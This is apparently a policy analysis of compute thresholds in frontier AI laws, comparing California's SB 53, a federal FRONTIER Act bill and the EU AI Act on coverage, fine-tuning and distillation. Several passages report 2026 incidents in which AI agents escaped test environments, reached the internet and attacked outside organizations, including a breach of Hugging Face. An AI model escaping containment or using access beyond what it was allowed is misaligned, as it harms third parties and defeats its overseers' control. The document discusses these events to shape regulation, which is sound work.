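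Efficiency gains undermine a fixed threshold in two ways. Better chips make each operation cheaper, so smaller firms can afford to train models above the threshold, which increases the number of covered developers. Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold and escape coverage.

The record of the largest models suggests that capability can rise without more training compute. In the research group Epoch AI's database of notable models, the largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4o as the largest of 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Yet in 2024 OpenAI also introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The compute figures are outside estimates, and Epoch AI tends to record new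 models late, so the comparison is only suggestive.

There is stronger evidence that highly capable models can fall below the American threshold. Bommasani and colleagues named eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. A month later, by Epoch's estimate, only two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so most of the eight must have been below the threshold that California adopted that September.

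One of them, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, was probably also below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With 32 billion parameters, it would have needed about 52 trillion tokens of initial training to reach that threshold, and the largest token count in the Commission's annex is 36 trillion.

The compute a model uses to answer questions further weakens training compute as a proxy for capability. A model with 40 billion active parameters uses about 8 × 10^13 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons for a million tokens, it uses about a thousand times as many operations and may solve a much harder problem, but its training compute is still 3.6 × 10^24. The customer may decide how long it reasons. Erben and colleagues conclude, partly for this reason, that the link between initial training and capability has weakened.

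Some dangerous systems are outside the laws because they are specialized systems rather than foundation models, so lowering the compute threshold would not bring them in. *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a 2022 experiment with one such system, an AI for designing drugs. Researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, though making a weapon takes much more than designing a molecule.

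### The SB 1047 veto

Smaller, specialized models were central to Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047, which would have covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

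The usual reply is that compute is only a first filter. The working group that Newsom convened after the veto (Bommasani et al.) advised against using compute thresholds alone and wrote that they may work best as an easy way to find developers that deserve a closer look.

The reply is sound, but it assumes a second filter exists. The EU has one, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on criteria such as its benchmark results, the size of its training data and its number of business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to such a model. California has no comparable filter, so a foundation model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is outside SB 53's main duties however capable it is, although the state encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

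Newsom's objection also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which uses the same compute threshold. SB 53 requires much less of the developers it covers, which addresses his concern about burdens but not his concern about small models. The veto didn't address small models either, since it left models of every size uncovered. His argument gives good reason to add another route into coverage but little reason to drop the compute test.

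### Testing for capability instead

The most direct alternative is to cover models based on what they can do. A law might apply to any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, whether it took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP to train. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

Someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. If the law requires only covered developers to run such tests, other developers have no duty to find out whether they are covered. A developer that does test its model decides how thorough the test is, and a weak test may leave it outside the law. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York law on AI to show the danger of letting companies decide whether they are covered. They also question which risk evaluations are trustworthy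 enough to carry legal weight.

A workable compromise is to use compute to decide which models must be tested, and compute and capability together to decide which face the full duties. For example, a law could require a short set of tests for every foundation model above 10^25 FLOP and keep the full duties for models that exceed 10^26 FLOP or do worryingly well on the tests. Even this would miss some capable models, as the QwQ-32B example shows, so the government would still need a power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP.

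### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A threshold can also be set relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which a regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months and covers any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest model had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for the next three months would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

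This keeps the regulator's workload fairly steady. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify from 2025 to 2028, though the 90% range is 6 to 35. That fits the view of Erben and colleagues that compute thresholds are best at picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

But a model doesn't become safer because someone else has trained a bigger one. If a rival then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a new model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would not be covered even if it could help someone make a nerve agent. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest training run, which a developer may keep secret.

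The EU's law already contains a moving standard. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to change as capabilities increase.

A moving threshold suits duties that depend on a limited pool of experts, such as detailed outside evaluations. Basic reporting takes little enough work to be required of every model above a fixed threshold.

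### How many models the thresholds will cover

The main argument for raising a fixed threshold is that, if left unchanged, it covers more models every year. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10^26. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The figures are running totals, so they include older models.

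| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

To get these figures, they projected the world's total AI computing, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of the total. The largest model's share was uncertain, so they ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values.

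The method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% ranges, but this is a fairly weak test because the method was built using data from those years. The database includes only notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. However, some of the models will never be on the market in Europe or the United States.

In April 2025, about 30 models were actually above 10^25 and two were above 10^26. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months. At that pace, there would be about 90 by December 2026, within the forecast range for the end of that year. This is an extrapolation, so an agency thinking of changing its threshold should start with a fresh count.

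A growing number of models is a weaker reason to raise the threshold than it seems. If ten companies train all 81 models, the government has ten safety frameworks to read, because each framework covers all of a developer's frontier models. Checking individual models does take more work as their number grows, but a legislature can limit that work by lightening the duties for models that tests show to be low-risk. Raising the American threshold to 10^27 at the end of 2028 would cut the median count from 81 to 27, but the excluded models would probably include every model that was above the threshold in 2025.

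### Who can change the number

| Law or proposal | Who can change the threshold | Review | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Yearly, with the first due by January 1, 2027 | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The Commerce Department, by regulation | At least every two years | Up only |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by delegated act | As needed | Up or down |
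| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Not settled; an agency would review the criteria | At least yearly | Not stated |

California chose the slowest method of changing its definition of a covered developer. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change it by regulation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments in September 2025 removed that power and gave the Department of Technology an advisory role instead. The department may recommend a different number or a different kind of test, including one based on capabilities. It must favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify.

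The threshold will change only if the legislature passes another bill. SB 53 became law in September and took effect the following January. If the department reports in January 2027 and a new bill follows the same timetable, a new threshold would apply from January 2028.

The EU can move faster because the AI Act allows the Commission to adjust the compute threshold, and to add benchmarks or other indicators, through delegated acts. These let the Commission change certain details of a law without passing a new one, though the European Parliament and the member states can object.

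Anthropic wants a government agency to review the coverage criteria at least once a year, with outside input. It says agency rules could play a broader role in keeping guidance current, subject to safeguards against too much discretion. It does not say whether the agency could change the 10^25 threshold itself, so a drafter who borrows the proposal would have to decide that.

### A power that only works upwards

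The July FRONTIER Act lets an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This restriction conflicts with the bill's instructions to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold.

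Suppose that in January 2027 it takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and that better methods cut this amount by two-thirds every year. The costs below use the earlier assumption that 10^26 FLOP costs $139 million.

| January of | Compute needed | Cost of the run | Above 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2 × 10^26 | $278 million | Yes |
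| 2028 | 6.7 × 10^25 | $93 million | No |
| 2029 | 2.2 × 10^25 | $31 million | No |
| 2030 | 7.4 × 10^24 | $10 million | No |

The rate is an assumption, but any steady decline leads to the same result. After a year, a developer could train the dangerous model without becoming a frontier developer, and after three years many more companies could afford it. The Under Secretary could publish a review explaining the problem, but only Congress could fix it.

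A higher federal threshold might also affect California. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. If the Commerce Department raised its threshold to 10^27, the state department would have a reason to recommend the same, although it could conclude that the higher threshold no longer served those purposes.

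There is a reasonable case for the restriction. Companies can plan more easily if they know that an agency cannot extend the law to them, and a legislature may want to keep that decision for itself. The power to raise the threshold also lets the agency stop covering models that have turned out to be harmless as the frontier advances.

But procedural limits can protect companies while still letting the agency change the threshold. The July bill already requires public notice and comment, and a delay of at least 180 days before a new threshold takes effect. A revised version could let the Under Secretary lower the threshold by no more than a factor of ten at a time, after publishing evidence that a model below it had reached a dangerous level of ability. It should also require evidence before an increase, since raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP would free a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP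 from future duties even though the model would be just as capable as before.

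## Covering unfinished training runs, internal models and modified versions

A compute threshold is simplest to apply to a finished model on the day its developer releases it. But a model can do harm before release, and other people can later turn it into new models. Drafters therefore have to decide when the law starts to apply to a model and which modified versions it covers.

### Training runs in progress

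SB 53 applies to developers before they finish their models. Its definitions, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, cover anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose a company has never trained a frontier model and now plans a run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the 100,000 chips assumed earlier, the run takes about 72 days and passes 10^26 on day 29. The company becomes a frontier developer on day 1, because it already intends to pass the threshold. If it had planned only 9 × 10^25 FLOP and decided on day 20 to extend the run past 10^26, it would become one on day 20. Chip reservations, budgets and training plans would show what it intended.

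California's definition of the model is less clear. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP, and this one has used only 6.9 × 10^25 by day 20. If the company lost control of the model that day, it could argue that it had nothing to report because the incident did not involve a frontier model. That argument is probably wrong, since nobody could initiate the training of a frontier model if the model became one only partway through. A drafter could remove the doubt by stating that a model counts as a frontier model from the start of any run in which the developer intends to pass the threshold.

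The July FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, makes the problem worse because it keeps the words "initiated the training of" but drops the reference to intention. A newcomer could therefore argue that the bill doesn't apply to it until day 29.

SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to tell anyone that it has started a large run. The EU, by contrast, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing its compute threshold or learning that it will, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out. From January 2027, a large frontier developer will need a current disclosure statement before it can develop a frontier model in New York, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). But the statement identifies the company and its owners, not its training runs.

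Some training runs end before they reach the planned total. If the company abandons its run on day 20, it has not used 10^26 FLOP and no longer intends to. On a literal reading of SB 53, it stops being a frontier developer unless it has trained another frontier model. It may still have a saved copy of the model, trained with more compute than Epoch AI estimates for any model of 2023. Under that reading, it can release the copy without a transparency report. The result is the same if the company planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and hardware faults ended the run at 9.7 × 10^25.

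Stopping a training run just below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is less of a loophole than it looks. A model that stops at 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP is no more dangerous because its developer planned a longer run, so it makes sense to treat it like any other model of that size. SB 53 also counts later training, so the developer can't avoid the threshold by resuming the run under a new project name. Another 5 × 10^24 FLOP would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^26. However, the law doesn't require a record of the stopped run. A drafter could require a developer that ends a planned frontier run early to report the final compute figure and to keep its calculations for as long as it keeps the weights.

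### Duties that begin before release

Under both SB 53 and the July bill, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Providing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A model that 5,000 of the developer's own employees use every day is therefore not deployed, nor is one lent to an outside testing laboratory.

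Cases in between are harder. For example, a developer might give an unreleased model to 50 companies, which use it for ordinary work and send back comments. The developer would call this evaluation, but the companies would be relying on the model much as customers do. A drafter could end the exception once outsiders use the model for their own business. The drafter should also specify whether an affiliate counts as a third party, because neither text does.

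Under the July bill, most duties do not wait for deployment.

| Duty in the July FRONTIER Act | When it applies | Who owes it | Includes models in internal use only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | By the time of deployment | Every frontier developer | No |
| Incident report | Within 72 hours of learning of the incident | Every frontier developer | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | Large developers | Yes |
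| Safety framework | Within 90 days of joining the tier, after a first-year grace period | Large developers | Yes |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Every three months, unless the agency agrees to another schedule | Large developers | Yes |
| Independent verifier's report | At least every six months | Very large developers | Yes |

The July bill requires the framework to explain how the developer reviews its test results and safeguards before deciding whether to use a model internally. California requires a review only before *extensive* internal use, and leaves the developer to decide when use becomes extensive. But California's framework must address the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight, which the July bill's list of topics omits. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing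 models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The July bill is also much better at bringing incidents to light. California requires a report on loss of control of a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July bill covers any "loss of control of such model" and any unauthorized access to the weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. It does not define loss of control, but agents that leave a test environment and break into another company's systems would very likely qualify. Cal OES decided that SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach, but the July bill probably would have required one.

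Quarterly summaries are slow by comparison, because a developer could finish a model the day after filing one and use the model for nearly three months before the next summary is due. The laboratory that spends heavily and earns only $10 million a year would not have to file summaries.

### What happened in 2026

The case for covering internal use used to rest mostly on predictions, but in 2026 models caused trouble outside the companies developing them, before release or during testing. Besides the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a later episode in which a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and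 evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, and its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

None of these incidents came close to causing 50 casualties, and they don't prove that internal models pose catastrophic risk. But they do show that an unreleased model can affect people who never agreed to use it. A law that applies only after release relies on developers to control everything a model affects before then, and two leading companies have now failed to do so.

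The incidents support requiring better containment, secure weights and prompt reporting before release. All three would have helped, and a company can apply them to every large model it trains. The incidents provide less support for requiring a full risk assessment of every intermediate version. Developers save many of these versions during a run, most differ little from the last, and the staff who would write the assessments are often the people who would otherwise be fixing the containment.

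There may also be more such incidents than the public knows about. The European Commission's Scientific Panel of independent experts raised that concern in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. The panel also said that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models while their security and safety practices were inadequate.

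### Emergency powers over development

The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide.

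A final order requires a written finding that the risk is imminent. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

This is the only power in the July bill that could stop a training run, so the uncertainty about unfinished models matters most here. If a model becomes a frontier model only when it passes 10^26 FLOP, the Secretary could not halt the 72-day run during its first 29 days, even if early results were alarming. Restoring California's "intends to use" wording and stating that the model counts as a frontier model from the start of training would fix this.

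The Secretary would also have to find out about the danger in time. An independent verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have to retain a verifier.

### The dispute over Europe's research exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened during testing, so the first serious dispute over enforcing the Act is about this exemption.

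Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny reports that he also thought it a stretch to say that a developer has put an agent into service because it escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official disagreed, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in Europe. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

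Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This theory does not depend on the escape itself.

Scannell's reading fits the text better for a model that has never been on sale, because an accidental escape is not a decision to put a product on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose, and these escapes were unintended.

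The Commission's case is stronger where the model was already on the market. The Next Web described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe, the Act's duties applied to it at the time, and a new round of testing would not obviously suspend them. Those duties include addressing the risk of loss of control, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists alongside chemical, biological and cyber risks. The duty to notify the Commission of a large training run can arise before there is any product, which also helps the Commission's case a little.

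The Commission has not asked for new legislation. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said on October 9 that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). Five days later she said the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the recipients, but Euronews reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

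On December 6, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January, and they could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

Drafters elsewhere should not copy the exemption, because even if the Commission wins on the official's theory, the Act would apply to a test only after the model had escaped. A company could run dangerous tests behind weak barriers for years without breaking any rule, as long as nothing escaped. Drafters would do better to exempt research from duties that make sense only for products, such as customer documentation, and to keep containment, weight security and incident reporting in force for any model above the compute threshold.

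### When a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility

Once a model is available, other companies start modifying it. By the end of 2024, the Hugging Face platform listed more than a million models, and Pistillo and Villalobos note that over 80,000 of them were modified versions of Meta's Llama. Most of the people who made those versions could not write a safety framework, and there would be little point in asking them to. But some modifications are so large that they amount to training a new model.

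When a developer fine-tunes its own model, SB 53 adds the fine-tuning compute to the compute already used to train it. Fine-tuning by a second company is the more difficult case.

Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's 10^26 threshold, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But California defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person" has used or intends to use. Neither company has used 10^26 FLOP, so on a literal reading the model has no frontier developer.

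Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the Act treats the model as posing systemic risk, the cutoff is one third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold instead. The table applies the different rules to a company that modifies another developer's model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, again assuming that 10^26 FLOP costs $139 million.

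| Rule | Compute at which the modifier becomes responsible | Cost of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, original compute known | Over 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $93 million |
| EU guidelines, original compute unknown | Over 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.6 million |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more, costing over $10 million | $42 million |
| SB 53, read literally | Over 10^26 FLOP of the modifier's own computing | $139 million |
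| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Unclear, possibly any amount | Unclear |

The last row reflects a drafting problem. The July bill applies to an entity that "has trained" a frontier model but, unlike California's law, does not refer to the computing power that the person itself used. A start-up that spends $500 fine-tuning a published frontier model might therefore count as having trained one and owe a transparency report when it released the result, which is surely not what the sponsors want.

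Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower fraction, for a slightly different purpose. They would count fine-tuning toward the compute threshold only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, in one step or in several. They derive this figure from scaling laws for a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text. Measured loss varies by about 1% in the experiments they use, so the smallest improvement that is clearly real is about 2%, which takes about 14.4% more training compute.

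It is a sensible way to tell a new model from an adjusted one, and it would resolve the example above. The second company would become responsible for the result because it added 22% to the original compute, whereas under the EU's one-third rule it would not. For a developer's own models, though, SB 53's method of counting everything is simpler and harder to dispute.

Neither fraction is a good measure of danger. The 15% figure is about general ability, but fine-tuning often greatly changes a single skill. Pistillo and Villalobos show large gains on particular tasks, including mathematics, from fine-tuning that used less than a tenth of the original compute, and they cite one method that drastically improved performance with 0.1% to 1%. A company could train a model on virology papers, or train away its refusals to answer dangerous questions, and stay far below every limit in the table.

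A compute fraction therefore works best for deciding who has to write the documents. To address the danger from modified models, a drafter can require the original developer, before publishing the weights, to test what others could do by fine-tuning the model. The drafter can also hold anyone who modifies a model responsible, regardless of how much compute they use, if they deliberately remove safeguards or train the model for a listed dangerous ability.

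### "Substantial modification" in American texts

American lawmakers also have to decide when a developer's update to its own model requires a new transparency report. SB 53 requires one for a "substantially modified" model but does not define the phrase. A developer that updates its chatbot every two weeks has to decide for itself which updates qualify.

The July bill's definition covers only changes in how the developer deploys a model, which leaves out some of the most important updates. For example, a developer could use another 3 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning and release the improved model in the same chatbot, with the same features. The model might be far better at finding software flaws, but its deployment would not have changed. The developer would have to report it only if it counted as a "new" model, a term the bill does not define.

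The definition of a substantial change is also partly circular. A change is substantial if it calls for a risk assessment, but the developer's own framework sets out how the developer decides whether a change is substantial. The bill requires the Under Secretary to issue criteria within 180 days, which may solve the problem. A better starting definition would cover any significant change to the model's weights, tools, safeguards or deployment, and would presume that a change is significant if the added training exceeds a set fraction of the original compute.

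### Distillation

A developer can also transfer a model's abilities to another model without copying the original's weights. In *distillation*, the developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher".

A student with 8 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens uses, by the standard formula:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10^13) = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

If the teacher used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the student used about a 400th as much. That is about a 20th of the EU's threshold and a 200th of the American one, and the computing costs roughly $670,000. Counting the compute used to generate the training data still leaves the student below both thresholds. If the teacher has 200 billion active parameters and generated all 10 trillion tokens privately, the Commission's method adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to about 4.5 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold.

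This matters because the student seems to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same compute. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, and other projects reported larger reductions. Pistillo and Villalobos, who collected this evidence, recommend that regulators allow for a reduction of up to about tenfold. The table applies that adjustment to three students, each trained on 10 trillion tokens.

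| Student's active parameters | Actual compute | Compute with tenfold adjustment | Thresholds passed after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^24 | None |
| 100 billion | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 | EU |
| 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | EU and American |

The smallest student is below every threshold even with the adjustment, which suggests that its general ability is far below the teacher's. The larger students are more worrying, because American law would not cover a model that performs like one above its threshold. The tenfold figure is rough, however. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure compute savings, and many of the models are several years old. General ability may also be the wrong measure, since a small student could keep one dangerous skill if its developer chose the training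 data to preserve it.

### New York's deleted clause

New York's original RAISE Act tried to close this gap. According to Cooley, it covered any model made from a frontier model through knowledge distillation. Because of the Act's $100 million spending test, the clause would not have covered a firm that spent $670,000 distilling someone else's model. It mainly targeted large developers that distilled their own models.

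The March 2026 amendments removed the clause after negotiations with Governor Hochul. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the Act or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise adopted California's definition of a frontier model, which does not mention distillation.

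Such a clause warrants caution because it would cover many weak student models. A developer would have to write a report for a small translation model merely because a frontier model produced its training examples. The boundary is also hard to draw. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, so almost any new model learns partly from the outputs of older ones. A company that buys training data may be unable to find out which model wrote it, let alone how much compute that model used.

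But without a clause, a large developer can avoid public reporting on the models it sells by training a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, keeping it for internal use, and releasing only a student with 100 billion parameters. Neither model would need a transparency report, because the company has not deployed the teacher and the student is too small. The state would receive confidential summaries about the company's use of the teacher, but the public would learn nothing about the risks of the student it was using. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers have ordinary commercial reasons to release models this way, and the gap would matter even if nobody set out to exploit it.

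The July FRONTIER Act addresses the problem only in an emergency. An emergency order against a frontier model would also cover modified copies of it and any model developed after the order that is "trained, in substantial part," on the original model's outputs, weights or internal representations. A student model finished before the order is not automatically covered, and the Secretary might not be able to name it in a separate order because it is too small to be a frontier model. The order also binds only the developer, its affiliates, their successors and people who knowingly act with them, so an independent company could keep training students on outputs it had already collected.

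The July bill's "in substantial part" wording would be a good basis for a narrower version of New York's clause. The narrower clause could apply when a developer or its affiliate releases a student of the developer's own frontier model, because the developer knows the teacher's compute and has already assessed its risks. The developer would run a short set of dangerous-capability tests on the student and publish the results in a transparency report. A student that retained the teacher's dangerous abilities would be subject to the full duties, but a translation model, for example, would pass easily. The clause should also cover students of students, because a developer could otherwise avoid it by distilling twice.

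## Wording the test for excluding a model

A compute threshold will sometimes cover a model that could never cause a catastrophe. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that turns written descriptions into video. The model was trained on a broad data set and suits a wide range of tasks, so it may well count as a foundation model, but it cannot write software or answer questions about chemistry. A legislature could sensibly exempt its developer from some duties. The exclusion is hard to word, because it must not also cover a chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent but usually refuses.

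An obvious first draft would exclude any model that is "incapable of posing a material catastrophic risk." This wording is less strict than it sounds, because "incapable" and "material" each have several meanings and a developer preparing to exclude a model has an incentive to choose the most convenient ones. No enacted law appears to use the phrase. The closest legal wording is in the 2024 drafts of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The EU's AI Act has an exclusion based on its own term, "systemic risk."

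### What "incapable" can mean

On the strictest reading, a model is incapable only if it has no dangerous ability under any conditions. No large model could pass that test, because enough further training can give almost any large network new abilities. Someone who obtained the video model's weights and spent another 2 × 10^26 FLOP training it on text might end up with a dangerous language model. But that person would have paid about $278 million for a new frontier model, to which the video company had contributed very little.

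A more useful reading is that the model has no dangerous ability even with the tools and further training that people could foreseeably use. A skilled outsider might connect the model to a search engine, let it reason for hours, fine-tune it on specialist papers or train away its refusals. Without a limit on effort, this reading becomes the strict one again. Pistillo and Villalobos cited a method that drastically improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, so 1% is a reasonable starting limit. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, that is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $2.8 million at the prices assumed earlier.

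Under the loosest reading, "incapable" means that the risk remaining after safeguards is low. Suppose a chatbot gives expert-level help with a nerve agent when its developer tests it without safeguards. The developer then adds refusal training, a filter and account monitoring, which together stop 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests. The remaining risk may now be low enough to justify a release. The chatbot would then count as incapable, although its underlying ability has not changed.

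That result is dangerous because safeguards fail. If people make 20,000 harmful requests, 20 get an answer. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filter or the monitoring, so Anthropic does not count a model as safe if someone could steal it. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment, which was also a safeguard.

An exclusion based on residual risk has a worse legal effect, because it removes the developer's duty to keep the safeguards the exclusion depends on. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, which contains its commitments to safeguards. If the chatbot's developer obtained a full exclusion, it could then switch off the filter without breaking any commitment under the law.

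Developers' own documents usually assess a model's ability separately from its safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations". Anthropic's June proposal puts the risk that remains after safeguards in a separate part of the risk report. Safeguards then help determine how strict the conditions for releasing a model are, but the model stays covered.

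It can be hard to tell a safeguard from a real lack of ability, as when a developer removes virology papers from the training data so that the model never learns the subject. To decide under the limit on effort, the developer puts the papers back, trains the model on them with up to 1% of the original compute, and tests it again. If the ability appears, the model does not count as incapable.

### What "material" can mean

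SB 53 uses "material" and "materially" in at least three ways. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk," which concerns how likely the harm is. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, which concerns its role as a cause. One type of reportable incident requires "materially increased catastrophic risk," which compares the risk with its earlier level.

The word "material" gives little guidance on how likely a harm must be. One reader might dismiss a 1 in 1,000 chance of 50 deaths, while another would treat a 1 in 100,000 chance as serious. The statute gives no number, and one would be hard to enforce because nobody can measure such small probabilities with much confidence.

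A model's contribution is easier to reason about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, recommends in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) mapping the pathways from a model to a severe outcome and identifying where the model would help an adversary. A model that only tidies a terrorist group's list of supplies has contributed something, but the contribution is not material unless the model does something like solve a production problem that had stopped the group for six months.

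The third meaning, added risk, depends on a baseline. Suppose a group of novices has a 1% chance of making a working weapon with textbooks and a search engine, and a 3% chance with the model's help. The model has tripled their chance and added two percentage points. If the figures were 0.01% and 0.03%, the model would still triple their chance but add only 0.02 percentage points. A developer seeking an exclusion would report the increase in percentage points, while a critic would report that the chance had tripled.

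Industry practice doesn't settle the wording. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that all current thresholds describe the help a model gives as "significant," "meaningful" or "material," and that developers still have to judge for themselves what those words mean.

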